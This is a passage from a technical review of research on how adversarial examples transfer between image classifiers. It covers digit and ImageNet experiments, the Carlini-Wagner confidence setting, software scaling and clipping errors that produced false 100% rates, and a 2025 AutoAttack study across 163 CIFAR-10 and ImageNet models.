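Some transfer comes from the data rather than from anything in particular that the models learned. Tramèr and colleagues moved every 3 a distance of 4 in the direction from the average 3 to the average 7, and every 7 the same distance the opposite way, which requires no model. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic one, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. They prove that such shifts must have some success against any classifier whose final layer points roughly along the difference between the class averages and whose internal features preserve that difference. Accurate linear and quadratic models of this task meet both conditions, so they are bound to share adversarial examples. The convolutional network does not preserve the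 direction well enough for the guarantee to apply.

Images that fool one model don't always fool another, even when both models are accurate and easy to fool. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by slightly altering images of 3s and 7s. Before the alteration, a linear and a quadratic classifier both exceeded 98% accuracy, and adversarial examples transferred between them more than 60% of the time. The researchers then gave two pixels at the centre of each image positive or negative values, with opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7.

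A linear classifier cannot use this clue, because each of the two pixels is positive half the time in both classes and no weighted sum of them separates matching signs from opposite ones. It still classifies by the digit's shape. A quadratic classifier can multiply the two pixels together, and the sign of the product always identifies the class. After training on the altered images, both models were still easy to fool, but the attacks did not transfer between them. An ordinary gradient attack on the shape fooled the linear model but not the quadratic one, while changing the centre pixels to reverse the sign of their product fooled only the quadratic model.

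Tramèr et al. acknowledge that the example is artificial, and it doesn't show how often real datasets contain such alternative clues. But it does show that vulnerability and accuracy don't guarantee transfer, because the models also have to rely on similar features.

Later work reached the same result on ordinary images by changing how the models are trained. Wiedeman and Wang (2021), in *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, trained pairs of networks on MNIST and found that the features in one were close to a linear transformation of those in the other, however different their parameters were. Adding a penalty for this correlation reduced transfer considerably with little loss of accuracy, though the benefit shrank as the changes to the images grew larger. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*,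 trained five networks to classify CIFAR-10 photographs by vote, with a penalty for aligned gradients. They computed the attacks on five separately trained networks of the same design, with a perturbation budget of 0.03, or about 8/255. The most effective attack reduced accuracy to 8.6% for an ordinary ensemble of small residual networks and 50.0% for the diverse one, which was about five points less accurate on clean images. At three times the budget, the diverse ensemble's accuracy was only 11.7%.

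The figure for the ordinary ensemble shows very strong transfer on photographs at a commonly used perturbation budget. However, the attacker averaged the loss over five source models with the target's architecture, which AutoAttack does not do.

In the altered-digit example, a single change could still fool both classifiers if it combined the attack on the shape with the attack on the centre pixels. Shared adversarial examples existed, and an attack on one model had no reason to find them. The same distinction limits the theorems on transfer. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a smooth function generates the images from random vectors, stretching distances by at most a factor $L$. If two classifiers disagree on a share $\delta$ of images and no class is too large, the probability that some single change of length at most $\eta$ alters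 both their answers is at least

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\, e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2} - 2\delta$$

With $\eta = 2L$ and 5% disagreement, this comes to 73%. The theorem guarantees that the change exists for that share of images, but not that an attack on either classifier would produce it.

Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, show that even linear classifiers can share an adversarial direction when the natural attack on one doesn't transfer to another. All linear classifiers that separate the same training set share the adversarial direction given by the separator that stays as far as possible from both classes. But the natural attack on a classifier moves the input at right angles to that classifier's own boundary, and a figure in the paper shows two classifiers for which this move never crosses the other's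 boundary, however far it goes.

### Larger image networks

None of the 2017 experiments on shared directions used photographs. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* extended the counting method to the usual limit on how much each pixel can change and applied it to Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier. For 30% of the 500 images tested, it found more than 50 orthogonal directions that fooled the network. That is a large adversarial region, but the experiment did not test those directions on a second model.

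Paiton and colleagues describe such regions in much more detail, also for one network at a time. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the closest point on the decision boundary of a ResNet-50, then the closest in a direction orthogonal to the first, and so on. They stopped after finding 50 directions for every image. A change of length 0.5 along any of the first ten directions fooled the undefended network on every image. By comparison, a change of 8/255 to every colour value has a length of 1.74. Between these directions the distance to the boundary mostly grew smoothly, which supports the view that adversarial examples fill large connected regions rather than being isolated points.

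Paiton and colleagues repeated the measurements on a second architecture, a WideResNet-70, and found similar distances and curvature, but they compared only averages. Two networks can have boundaries equally close to an image in completely different directions, and the study did not test whether images that fooled one network fooled the other. The results strengthen the 2017 argument's premise that the adversarial region around a photograph has many dimensions, but they do not show how much of that region two networks share.

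The convolutional digit networks seem to share less adversarial space than the headline figure of 25 dimensions implies, and the ImageNet tests in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* also suggest limited sharing. With a budget of 16/256, about four times the usual one, a single gradient step computed on Inception v3 raised that network's error rate to 69.6%. The same images gave Inception ResNet v2 an error rate of 38.0%, compared with 19.6% on clean images. Adding a small random step before the gradient step raised the error rate on Inception v3 to 80.0% but lowered it on Inception ResNet v2 to 35.7%. The paper also reports that attacks with many steps transferred less well than single-step attacks, and AutoAttack's first attack takes up to 100 steps.

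## ImageNet classifiers, 2016 to 2021: low rates and misleading high ones

Other ImageNet experiments between 2016 and 2021 produced transfer rates from 0% to 100%. The rates varied mostly because some attacks changed the image more than others, and several of the highest rates came from errors in software settings.

### Large changes and small ones

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) ran the first extensive transfer study on ImageNet in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They used five pretrained networks. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 share a design but differ in their number of layers, while VGG-16 and GoogLeNet have other designs. They picked 100 validation images that all five networks labelled correctly, so the target's error rate on the adversarial images is also the transfer rate.

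Their main attack used Adam, a standard optimisation routine, for 100 steps to make the correct label as improbable as possible. Instead of setting a fixed budget, the researchers controlled the size of the change through the step size. They reported it as the root mean square deviation (RMSD), a kind of average change per colour value on the 0 to 255 scale. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows an RMSD of at most 4.

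| Change to the image | RMSD | Transfer rate, lowest and highest pair |
|---|---|---|
| 100 optimisation steps, small steps | 1.2 to 1.6 | 0% and 16% |
| 100 optimisation steps, large steps | 22.5 to 23.8 | 61% and 95% |
| One large step along the gradient | 23.5 to 23.7 | 75% and 93% |
| Random noise, for comparison | 23.6 | 14% and 33% |

Both optimised attacks fooled their source model on every image, so white-box success did not predict the difference in transfer. The study became known for the high rates in the second row, but an attack at today's usual budget is much closer in size to the one in the first row. The noise row shows that noise with no adversarial direction made GoogLeNet mislabel a third of the images, so some of the transfer at this size comes from general damage to the image.

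Liu and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the gradients of each pair of networks. The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and it averaged between 0.01 and 0.04. They concluded that Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of transfer, that different models learn similar weights, does not hold for large ImageNet networks.

A rough calculation shows how images can transfer anyway. If the target's loss is linear, a change of length $\ell$ along the source's gradient raises that loss as much as a change of length $\ell \cos\theta$ along the target's own gradient, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. With a cosine of 0.02, an RMSD of 23 along the source's gradient is equivalent to about 0.46 along the target's. That is a substantial attack, since AutoAttack fooled an undefended ImageNet network on nearly every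 image at 0.5/255. With the same cosine, a perturbation of 4/255 is equivalent to at most 0.08. The loss is far from linear over such long distances, so these figures show only the order of magnitude, but they fit the contrast between the first two rows.

The angle cannot fully explain the transfer rates, because it is the same in both directions but the rates differ. Images computed on GoogLeNet fooled the three ResNets 61% to 66% of the time, while images computed on the ResNets fooled GoogLeNet 82% to 88% or 89% of the time. Noise also fooled GoogLeNet more easily than any of the other networks.

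Liu and colleagues took one photograph of an anemone fish and mapped five networks' answers on a plane through it, with VGG-16's gradient as one axis and a random direction as the other. The outer boundaries of the regions that the networks labelled correctly lay close together, but VGG-16's region also contained a small hole of wrong answers that the other networks lacked. A small change can fool VGG-16 alone by landing in that hole, while a large change passes the boundary that all five networks roughly share. The map covers only one image, however, and a further test on ResNet-152 did not show a single boundary. As the researchers moved another image further along VGG-16's gradient, ResNet-152's answer became wrong, returned to the correct label, then became wrong again and stayed wrong.

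### Any wrong label against a chosen one

For the targeted attack, Liu and colleagues hand-picked a wrong label for each image that was far in meaning from the true one. The source network gave the chosen label every time, while the other networks gave it for 0% to 4% of the images. When the RMSD was raised from about 23 to about 31, the highest rate among the other networks was 5%.

The map of answers suggests one reason. At most 21 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels appeared on any network's plane, so a move along one gradient can reach few labels. Accordingly, single-step targeted attacks produced the chosen label for only about 1% of images, even on the source network. An attack with 100 steps can make the source network give almost any label, but the path it takes depends on details of that network. Chosen labels transferred in large numbers only when the researchers attacked several networks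 at once.

When two networks both mislabelled an untargeted image computed on VGG-16, they gave it the same wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases, a high share given 999 possible wrong labels. "Jigsaw puzzle" was the most common wrong label for four of the five networks and the second most common for GoogLeNet, and VGG-16 gave it to 15% of the images. Changes of this size probably add a visible texture that several networks classify the same way, which may explain some of the agreement.

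In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su and colleagues (2018) extended the comparison to 18 ImageNet networks, or 306 source-target pairs. They also found that untargeted attacks transferred far more often than targeted ones. Adversarial images computed on VGG networks transferred consistently well, and images transferred more easily between networks of the same design but different depths, such as two ResNets or two DenseNets. Liu and colleagues had seen no reliable advantage within the ResNet family, but their 100 images per pair were too few to detect a modest one.

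For the iterated gradient sign attack, which is PGD without a random start, transfer improved as the budget grew and usually fell as the number of steps rose. This fits Liu and colleagues' table, where one gradient step transferred about as well as 100 optimisation steps, and clearly better from GoogLeNet to the ResNets. Su and colleagues' main transfer test used a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 19 times the usual 4/255, so its rates belong with those for the large changes in the table above.

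### The Carlini-Wagner attack and its confidence setting

One attack did much worse than the others in the tests by Su and colleagues. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, had designed it to find the smallest change that works, and researchers soon adopted it alongside PGD as a standard test. Its $\ell_2$ version looks for the image $x'$ that minimises

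$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x'), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where $Z(x')_i$ is the logit for class $i$, $t$ is the label that the attacker wants, and $c$ sets the balance between a small change and a successful one. The number $\kappa$ is the confidence setting. It fixes how far the wanted label's logit must lead all the others before the attack stops pushing.

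Suppose the wanted label has a logit of 9 and its nearest rival 11. Then $f$ is 2, and the attack can lower it by closing the gap. With $\kappa = 0$, $f$ reaches its minimum of 0 as soon as the two logits are equal. After that, only the distance term can fall, so the attack moves the image back towards the original as far as it can while keeping the wanted label. The image ends up almost exactly on the source classifier's decision boundary, as it does with FAB. With $\kappa = 20$, the attack continues until the wanted label leads by 20, which takes the image deeper into that label's region and requires a larger change.

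*Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, 2018) showed, without using a second network, that adversarial images on the decision boundary can fail when the attacked network changes slightly. The paper attacked small networks trained on CIFAR-10, MNIST and traffic signs, then added slight random noise to the attacked network's weights. For targeted attacks with the confidence setting $\kappa = 0$, which leaves images on the boundary, the noise raised accuracy on the adversarial images from nearly zero by as much as 69.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 66.3 on MNIST. At higher confidence settings, the noise no longer helped.

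PGD, like APGD, keeps raising the loss after the label flips and usually uses its whole budget, so its images have more margin. As expected, *TREND* (2020) reports that PGD images transferred more readily than those from DeepFool or from the Carlini-Wagner attack at $\kappa = 0$. In its tests, the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images were low-confidence and tailored to one network.

Raising $\kappa$ should then improve the attack's transfer, and it did in Carlini and Wagner's test. The success rate rose steadily from $\kappa = 0$ and levelled off near 100% at about $\kappa = 20$. When the target used distillation, a defence that retrains a network on another network's output probabilities, the rate reached 100% only at $\kappa = 40$. *TREND* also reports better transfer at $\kappa = 30$, but with larger changes to the inputs.

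Raising $\kappa$ has helped much less between ImageNet networks of different designs. Su and colleagues found only a slight improvement, and the attack still transferred worse than the other attacks. *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples* (Lindqvist, 2021) raised $\kappa$ from 0 to 100 for images computed on InceptionV3. The largest change to a colour value grew from about 3/255 to about 34/255, but the transfer rate rose only from 17% to 22% on VGG19 and from 12% to 17% on ResNet50. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) tested commercial image classifiers run by Amazon and Baidu, and likewise found that $\kappa$ was neither a good measure of transferability nor a good way to raise it.

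These results are compatible. As Lindqvist points out, Carlini and Wagner had tested their images on a classifier similar to the source. A high $\kappa$ guarantees that an image lies well past the source's boundary, in a direction chosen for the source. That is enough to fool the target if its boundary runs roughly parallel to the source's, but if the two gradients are nearly at right angles, most of the extra distance does not move the image toward the target's boundary. Logits also have no common scale, so a lead of 20 may be large in one network and ordinary in another.

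### Rates of 6% and false rates of 100%

Lindqvist asked why low transfer between well-known networks had gone unnoticed, and the explanation offered is that few people had looked. The earliest tests used small, simple networks. The original DeepFool paper contained no transfer tests, and the paper that established PGD tested transfer only between networks of the same architecture that differed in size or random initialisation. Guidelines for testing defences recommended computing transfer attacks on a model as similar as possible to the defended one, which is sensible for finding a defence's weak points but doesn't measure transfer between dissimilar models. Later work on transfer concentrated on attacks built to increase it. "Unnoticed" is slightly overstated, since Liu and colleagues had published very low rates for small changes in 2016, though in an appendix.

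Lindqvist used 1,000 random ImageNet validation images and three undefended networks, InceptionV3, VGG19 and ResNet50. The transfer rate is the share of images that the target mislabels, out of those that the source labelled correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. The table converts all pixel changes to the 0 to 255 scale.

| Source | Untargeted attack | Average largest change | InceptionV3 fooled | VGG19 fooled | ResNet50 fooled |
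|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | Carlini-Wagner $\ell_2$, $\kappa = 0$ | about 3 | source | 17% | 12% |
| VGG19 | Carlini-Wagner $\ell_2$, $\kappa = 0$ | 2.2 | 6% | source | 11% |
| ResNet50 | Carlini-Wagner $\ell_2$, $\kappa = 0$ | 1.7 | 9% | 17% | source |
| InceptionV3 | PGD, corrected budget | about 8 | source | 19% | 14% |
| VGG19 | PGD | 8 | 34% | source | 31% |
| ResNet50 | PGD | 8 | 36% | 42% | source |
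| InceptionV3 | PGD, uncorrected budget | about 254 | source | 100% | 100% |
| InceptionV3 | Carlini-Wagner $\ell_\infty$ | about 128 | source | 97% | 100% |
| VGG19 | Carlini-Wagner $\ell_\infty$ | 145 | 100% | source | 100% |
| ResNet50 | Carlini-Wagner $\ell_\infty$ | 144 | 100% | 100% | source |

The rates for the $\ell_2$ attack are low, between 6% and 17%, and may still overstate the transfer because the definition doesn't require the target to have labelled the clean image correctly. The five networks that Liu and colleagues downloaded mislabelled 25% to 32% of clean validation images. They mislabelled a smaller share of the images that another network gets right, but those errors could easily account for most of the measured transfer.

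The rates of 100% come from two errors of scale. Lindqvist initially gave PGD a budget of 8 for all three networks, but their inputs have different ranges. Inputs to VGG19 and ResNet50 span 255 units, so a budget of 8 means 8/255. The software for InceptionV3 first divides each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255, by 127.5 and subtracts 1, so its inputs run from −1 to 1. No value on that scale can move by more than 2, so a budget of 8 sets no limit. The attack turned the photographs into noise that a person would also have mislabelled, and the other networks mislabelled every one. Correcting the budget to 8/127.5 lowered the rates from 100% to 19% on VGG19 and 14% on ResNet50.

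The second error was in the Carlini-Wagner $\ell_\infty$ attack, which Lindqvist ran with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used library. The library automatically set the range to which it clipped the images, apparently to 0 to 1. VGG19 and ResNet50 subtract the average ImageNet colour from each image, so their inputs run from about −104 to 151 in the first colour channel, and on that scale everything between 0 and 1 is practically one shade. In the ResNet50 images, an average of 149,604 of the 150,528 values became exactly zero, which left the "adversarial" images blank. For InceptionV3, the clipping flattened only the darker values, and some photographs remained recognisable.

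The study's pixel measurements suggest that the same clipping also affected the PGD rates of 31% to 42%, which Lindqvist treats as genuine. In PGD images for VGG19 and ResNet50, positive values had moved down by the full budget and negative values had moved up by it. PGD should move each value in whichever direction raises the loss, so positive values should go up in some places and down in others. If the software clipped every value to between 0 and 1 and then brought it back within the budget, nearly every value would end up 8 units closer to zero regardless of the gradient, which is the pattern Lindqvist found.

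A separate test supports this reading. When Lindqvist gave the single-step attack a budget of 160, the largest change was 151.061, exactly the distance from the brightest possible value in the first channel to zero. Clipping is a likelier cause of the pattern than the one Lindqvist gives, which is the way these networks prepare their inputs. Lindqvist also proposes using the pattern to detect attacks. If clipping is the cause, the images for VGG19 and ResNet50 were ordinary photographs with slightly reduced contrast, and 31% to 42% is the transfer rate among the photographs for which that reduction was enough to fool the source model. The InceptionV3 images were partly affected too, since their darkest values also rose by the full corrected budget.

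The $\ell_2$ results are more reliable. They came from a different library, CleverHans, and Lindqvist saw no such regularity in the images' pixels. But the attack produced no usable images for VGG19 or ResNet50 at $\kappa = 100$, and none for any network when it was targeted. Zhou and colleagues had reported almost 100% white-box success for the targeted version on smaller datasets, so the settings may have been wrong here too.

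Looking at the images or checking the size of the changes would easily have exposed both false rates. An average change of 254 out of 255 cannot be a small perturbation. A transfer rate near 100% means little unless the paper also reports, on a stated scale, how much the finished images differ from the originals.

### How much depends on the photographs

In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) held the attacks and networks fixed and varied the images. They used seven ImageNet networks, including two vision transformers (a newer design), and kept the 19,025 validation images that all seven labelled correctly. On each network they ran PGD with a budget of 38/255 and the Carlini-Wagner $\ell_2$ attack with $\kappa = 20$. They chose 38/255 after observing that at 45/255 or more, over two thirds of transfer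 attempts succeeded and the changes became easy to see.

The researchers counted transfer generously. Both attacks aimed at a random wrong label, but any wrong answer from another network counted as transfer. The researchers also checked the unfinished image against the other six networks after every step, and kept the smallest change that fooled each one. An attacker without access to the target network could not do this, so the rates are probably higher than if only the finished images had been tested.

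To see how much a study's result depends on chance, they drew 1,000 of the 19,025 images at random, measured transfer between the two transformers, and repeated this 10,000 times. They then drew from images likely to be hard or easy to attack, which they identified by the ratio of the network's second-highest class probability to its highest on the clean image. A ratio near 1 means the network was almost undecided between the two classes.

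| Images drawn from | PGD: lowest, average, highest | Carlini-Wagner: lowest, average, highest |
|---|---|---|
| All 19,025 images | 38.7%, 44.7%, 51.2% | 9.4%, 14.6%, 19.2% |
| The tenth with the lowest ratio | 23.2%, 27.5%, 30.8% | 2.0%, 3.8%, 5.4% |
| The tenth with the highest ratio | 69.2%, 72.8%, 77.4% | 40.1%, 44.2%, 49.7% |

The 12.5-point gap that the paper stresses between the highest and lowest PGD rates in its draws is about the size expected from ordinary sampling error. With a true rate of 44.7%, the rates in samples of 1,000 images from this set have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and the highest and lowest of 10,000 such rates should lie roughly six points above and below the average. A single estimate from 1,000 random images would usually fall within three points of the true rate. With 100 images, as in the study by Liu and colleagues, the margin is eight to ten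 points for rates between 50% and 80%.

Selecting images by a rule can change the transfer rate far more than selecting them at random. With the same networks and settings, the average rate was 27.5% for PGD and 3.8% for the Carlini-Wagner attack on the tenth of images classified most confidently, and 72.8% and 44.2% on the tenth classified least confidently. Studies commonly require every model to label the clean image correctly, which has a milder version of the same effect. The more models a study includes, the more uncertain images it discards, and the lower its transfer rates are likely to be.

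When Ozbulak and colleagues applied uniform noise, Gaussian noise and contrast changes within the same 38/255 limit instead of an adversarial attack, 9,392 of the images (about 49%) changed label on at least one network. For 3,445 images, however, neither attack produced an adversarial example that transferred between any of the 42 pairs of networks.

A follow-up, *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021), examined which wrong labels the transferred images received. In about 71% of cases, the label was already among the network's top five for the clean photograph. Many of these labels are similar to the correct one. ImageNet has 130 classes of dogs and other canines, and 85% of the transferred images made from canine photographs were classified as another canine class. This helps explain the gap that Liu and colleagues found between untargeted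 and targeted transfer. An untargeted image succeeds if the target network mistakes one dog breed for a similar one, while their targeted images had to produce a particular label with an unrelated meaning.

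## AutoAttack images tried on 163 other classifiers

Unlike the ImageNet transfer experiments up to 2021 described above, a November 2025 study by Fenaux and colleagues used AutoAttack. It tested the resulting images on 163 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Images computed on undefended classifiers fooled other undefended classifiers about 96% of the time on CIFAR-10 and about 36% on ImageNet, but had almost no effect on defended ones.

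### The models, images and budgets

Fenaux and colleagues gathered 190 pretrained models and excluded nine. Some of the nine were specialised for making predictions, so one attack that retrains its source model couldn't use them, and the rest caused memory problems. They used 18 of the remaining 181 models as sources and 163 as targets.

| Dataset | Undefended sources | Defended sources | Undefended targets | Defended targets |
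|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 66 |
| ImageNet | 8 | 3 | 68 | 17 |

The undefended CIFAR-10 models all come from one public repository of training code, and the undefended ImageNet models come from the collection that accompanies PyTorch. The defended models are entries on RobustBench, where adversarial training is the most common defence. The researchers ranked the defended models for each dataset by their accuracy under a direct AutoAttack, and used the lowest, the median and the highest as sources.

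Fenaux and colleagues compared AutoAttack with eight attacks from the literature on transfer. All nine were untargeted and used RobustBench's perturbation budgets, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They were tested on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and the 5,000 ImageNet images that RobustBench uses. Fenaux and colleagues then used the results in a game-theoretic analysis of whether developers should reveal that they have defended a model.

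### AutoAttack's results

The table gives the average error of the target models on AutoAttack's images, with their error on clean images in the top row.

| Source of the images | CIFAR-10, undefended targets | CIFAR-10, defended targets | ImageNet, undefended targets | ImageNet, defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 5.98% | 12.28% | 24.22% | 28.34% |
| Undefended | 96.57% | 13.87% | 51.23% | 29.26% |
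| Defended, least robust | 16.22% | 19.17% | 25.86% | 30.47% |
| Defended, median | 16.55% | 25.05% | 28.68% | 33.09% |
| Defended, most robust | 19.67% | 23.92% | 28.09% | 33.22% |

The undefended CIFAR-10 targets were wrong more than 90% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random among the ten classes. The changes to the images must have steered the targets away from the correct label, as they did the source, because merely making the photographs unrecognisable could not lower accuracy below chance.

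Papernot and colleagues found comparable transfer rates, above 94%, between logistic regression models that classify digits, but their attack could change each pixel by about ten times as much. Their rates between deep networks were as low as 49%. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack's images fooled a dozen other networks nearly every time, which contradicts Co and colleagues' description of input-specific perturbations as tied to one model.

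AutoAttack images from undefended sources raised error on defended targets by only 1.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10, or 159 images in 10,000, and 0.92 points on ImageNet, or 46 images in 5,000. Even these small rises may not reflect adversarial transfer, because almost any small change to a photograph will flip a few borderline answers. SSAH, an attack designed to make its changes hard to see, hardly transfers even to undefended ImageNet targets, where it raised error by 1.64 points. Yet it raised error on defended ImageNet targets by 1.46 points, more than AutoAttack did. The study has no comparison with random noise, which would have shown how many answers flip without an adversarial attack.

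The defended targets are vulnerable when AutoAttack is run on them directly. They averaged 87.72% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, and the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench has 73.71% accuracy under attack. Attacking each target directly would therefore raise the average error by at least 14 points, and probably by much more, because most entries are weaker than the top one. Transfer from undefended sources raised the error by about a ninth of that minimum.

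### From a rise in error to a transfer rate

Dividing these rises in error by clean accuracy gives approximate transfer rates. To see how approximate they are, let $A$ be a target's accuracy on clean images, $b$ the share of all images whose label the attack turns from right to wrong, and $c$ the share it turns from wrong to right. The rise in error is $b - c$, so

$$\text{transfer rate} = \frac{b}{A} = \frac{\text{rise in error} + c}{A}$$

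The study does not report $c$. Setting $c$ to zero gives the lowest transfer rate consistent with the published figures. For undefended CIFAR-10 models, that rate is $90.59 / 94.02$, or about 96%. The same division gives the other rates below.

| Source of the images | CIFAR-10, undefended targets | CIFAR-10, defended targets | ImageNet, undefended targets | ImageNet, defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
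| Undefended | 96% | 1.8% | 36% | 1.3% |
| Defended, least robust | 10.9% | 7.9% | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| Defended, median | 11.2% | 14.6% | 5.9% | 6.6% |
| Defended, most robust | 14.6% | 13.3% | 5.1% | 6.8% |

The true value of $c$ is probably small, because the attack lowers the source's score for the correct label and so will seldom lead another model to choose it. But even a small $c$ matters a great deal when the rise in error is also small. If one in ten of the targets' original mistakes became correct answers, the rate for undefended ImageNet targets would go only from 36% to 39%, while the rate for defended ImageNet targets would quadruple from 1.3% to 5.2%. The lowest figures in the table are therefore best read as "a few per cent at most".

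The denominator of these rates also includes images that AutoAttack left unaltered because the source already misclassified them, if the target originally classified them correctly. Undefended ImageNet models misclassify about a quarter of clean images, and another model will classify some of those correctly. If such images made up 8% of the test set, the transfer rate among images that both models originally classified correctly would be $27.01 / (75.78 - 8)$, or 40% instead of 36%.

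Lastly, dividing one average by another gives more weight to the more accurate targets, but this makes little difference for the CIFAR-10 models because they have similar accuracy.

### Images from defended sources

AutoAttack transferred better to defended targets when the source was also defended. Replacing an undefended source with the median defended one increased the rise in these targets' error from 1.59 to 12.77 points on CIFAR-10 and from 0.92 to 4.75 points on ImageNet. Against undefended targets, the same replacement weakened the attack, cutting the rise from 90.59 to 10.57 points on CIFAR-10 and from 27.01 to 4.46 points on ImageNet.

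Fenaux and colleagues conclude that attacks work best when the source and target models are both defended or both undefended. The averages over all nine attacks support this on both datasets. They also say that earlier evaluations greatly underestimated the danger to defended models because they used only undefended sources. On CIFAR-10, the best attack from an undefended source raised the error of defended targets by 4.61 points, while the best from a defended source raised it by 17.19 points. Even the stronger attack left the defended targets with about 70% accuracy.

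The rates for defended sources probably understate how well AutoAttack's altered images transfer, because they include images that AutoAttack failed on and left unaltered. If a source misclassifies 7% of clean CIFAR-10 images and still classifies 70% correctly under attack, which would put it near the top of RobustBench, AutoAttack alters only the remaining 23%. If the study's most robust source was similar, and the researchers used the software's standard output, the 11.64-point rise on defended targets came from about 23% of the images. Roughly half of the altered images would have fooled the average defended target.

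Unlike AutoAttack, other attacks such as VNI-FGSM, a refinement of the iterated gradient sign attack, return a changed image even when it fails to fool the source. From the median defended source, VNI-FGSM raised the error of defended CIFAR-10 targets by 17.19 points, compared with 12.77 for AutoAttack, but it probably altered several times as many images.

AutoAttack must have had the most images to alter when it attacked the least robust source, yet the images from that source fooled defended targets least often on both datasets. Fenaux and colleagues tested whether a source's robustness matters in general. They ranked the defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness, drew one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used images made on each to attack all the other defended models. For every attack, the correlation between the source's robustness and how well its images transferred lay between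 −0.5 and 0.5.

They conclude that the source's robustness is not a significant factor, but ten sources are too few to say this so firmly. With ten points, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to nearly 0.9, so the experiment rules out only a very close relationship.

### One source model or several

How much the 96% means for an attacker depends on what the "undefended source" was, which Fenaux and colleagues do not specify. They say each attack used either the models named in its original paper or a fixed set of default models. Croce and Hein proposed no source models for transfer, so AutoAttack presumably ran on the default set. The study had four undefended CIFAR-10 sources in all. The researchers could have attacked one of them, several separately and averaged the results, or several jointly. AutoAttack's software accepts a single model,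 but a few lines of code can combine several networks into one by averaging their logits. A three-page version that Fenaux and colleagues presented in 2026 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, gives only averages over the nine attacks, so it does not show which source AutoAttack used.

A joint attack would make the result less surprising, because it looks for changes that fool all the source models at once, and such changes are more likely to fool another model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends joint attacks for this reason. Kariyappa and Qureshi had used one on five networks at nearly the same budget, and it reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 ensemble's accuracy to 8.6%.

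Attacks on a single source have generally transferred less well. *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2020) tested adversarial images from one undefended CIFAR-10 network on several others, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. One of its attacks, ILA+PGD, starts from a PGD image and improves its transfer by strengthening the perturbation's effect on one of the source's intermediate layers. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (2023) tested the plain iterated gradient sign attack on the same designs at half that budget. The table gives success rates on each target. GDAS is a network whose layout came from an automated search.

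| Target | Images from VGG-19, ILA+PGD, 8/255 | Images from ResNet-18, ILA+PGD, 8/255 | Images from ResNet-18, iterated gradient sign, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | source | 72.90% | 38.47% |
| Wide ResNet | 90.06% | 88.68% | 57.43% |
| ResNeXt | 91.04% | 88.88% | 58.61% |
| DenseNet | 88.44% | 86.44% | 53.23% |
| PyramidNet | 36.84% | 36.88% | 12.82% |
| GDAS | 75.44% | 74.20% | 40.52% |
| Average | 76.36% | 74.66% | 43.51% |

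Even the easiest target in the two ILA+PGD columns was below 96%, although ILA+PGD is designed to improve transfer and AutoAttack isn't. The choice of targets may explain part of the gap. The CIFAR-10 networks that Fenaux and colleagues attacked come from the same repository, and if they also share a training recipe, they may resemble each other more than these six do.

The images that AutoAttack leaves unaltered are another reason to suspect a joint attack on several networks. If the source were a single network with 94% accuracy, AutoAttack would have left unchanged the 6% of images that the network misclassified. A typical target might classify half of those correctly, which alone would give it 3% accuracy on the test set. The actual accuracy was 3.43%, so the attack would have had to succeed on more than 99% of the images that both models originally classified correctly. A single source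 could achieve this only if the targets were extremely similar to it. Several networks together make fewer mistakes, so AutoAttack leaves fewer images unaltered, and the changes it makes transfer better.

This evidence is circumstantial and depends on a guess about how often the models make the same mistakes. If the researchers instead attacked all four sources separately and averaged the results, even the weakest source must have produced an error of at least 86%, because the other three could not exceed 100%. In either case, AutoAttack's images can transfer almost completely between undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers. But if they attacked the sources jointly, an attacker with one arbitrary source model should expect an error below 96%.

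The same doubt applies to ImageNet, where the study had eight undefended sources. If AutoAttack ran on several of them jointly, the 36% probably overstates how often images from a single ImageNet network would transfer.

### AutoAttack compared with eight other attacks

On undefended targets, AutoAttack from undefended sources was the second most effective of the nine attacks on CIFAR-10 and the seventh on ImageNet.

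| Attack | Error of undefended CIFAR-10 targets | Error of undefended ImageNet targets |
|---|---|---|
| LGV | 98.43% | 63.13% |
| AutoAttack | 96.57% | 51.23% |
| Admix | 96.26% | 71.09% |
| PGN | 95.40% | 65.66% |
| OPS | 87.59% | 67.96% |
| VNI-FGSM | 85.55% | 58.16% |
| CDTP | 81.76% | 63.21% |
| BIA | 45.88% | 50.54% |
| SSAH | 9.26% | 25.86% |

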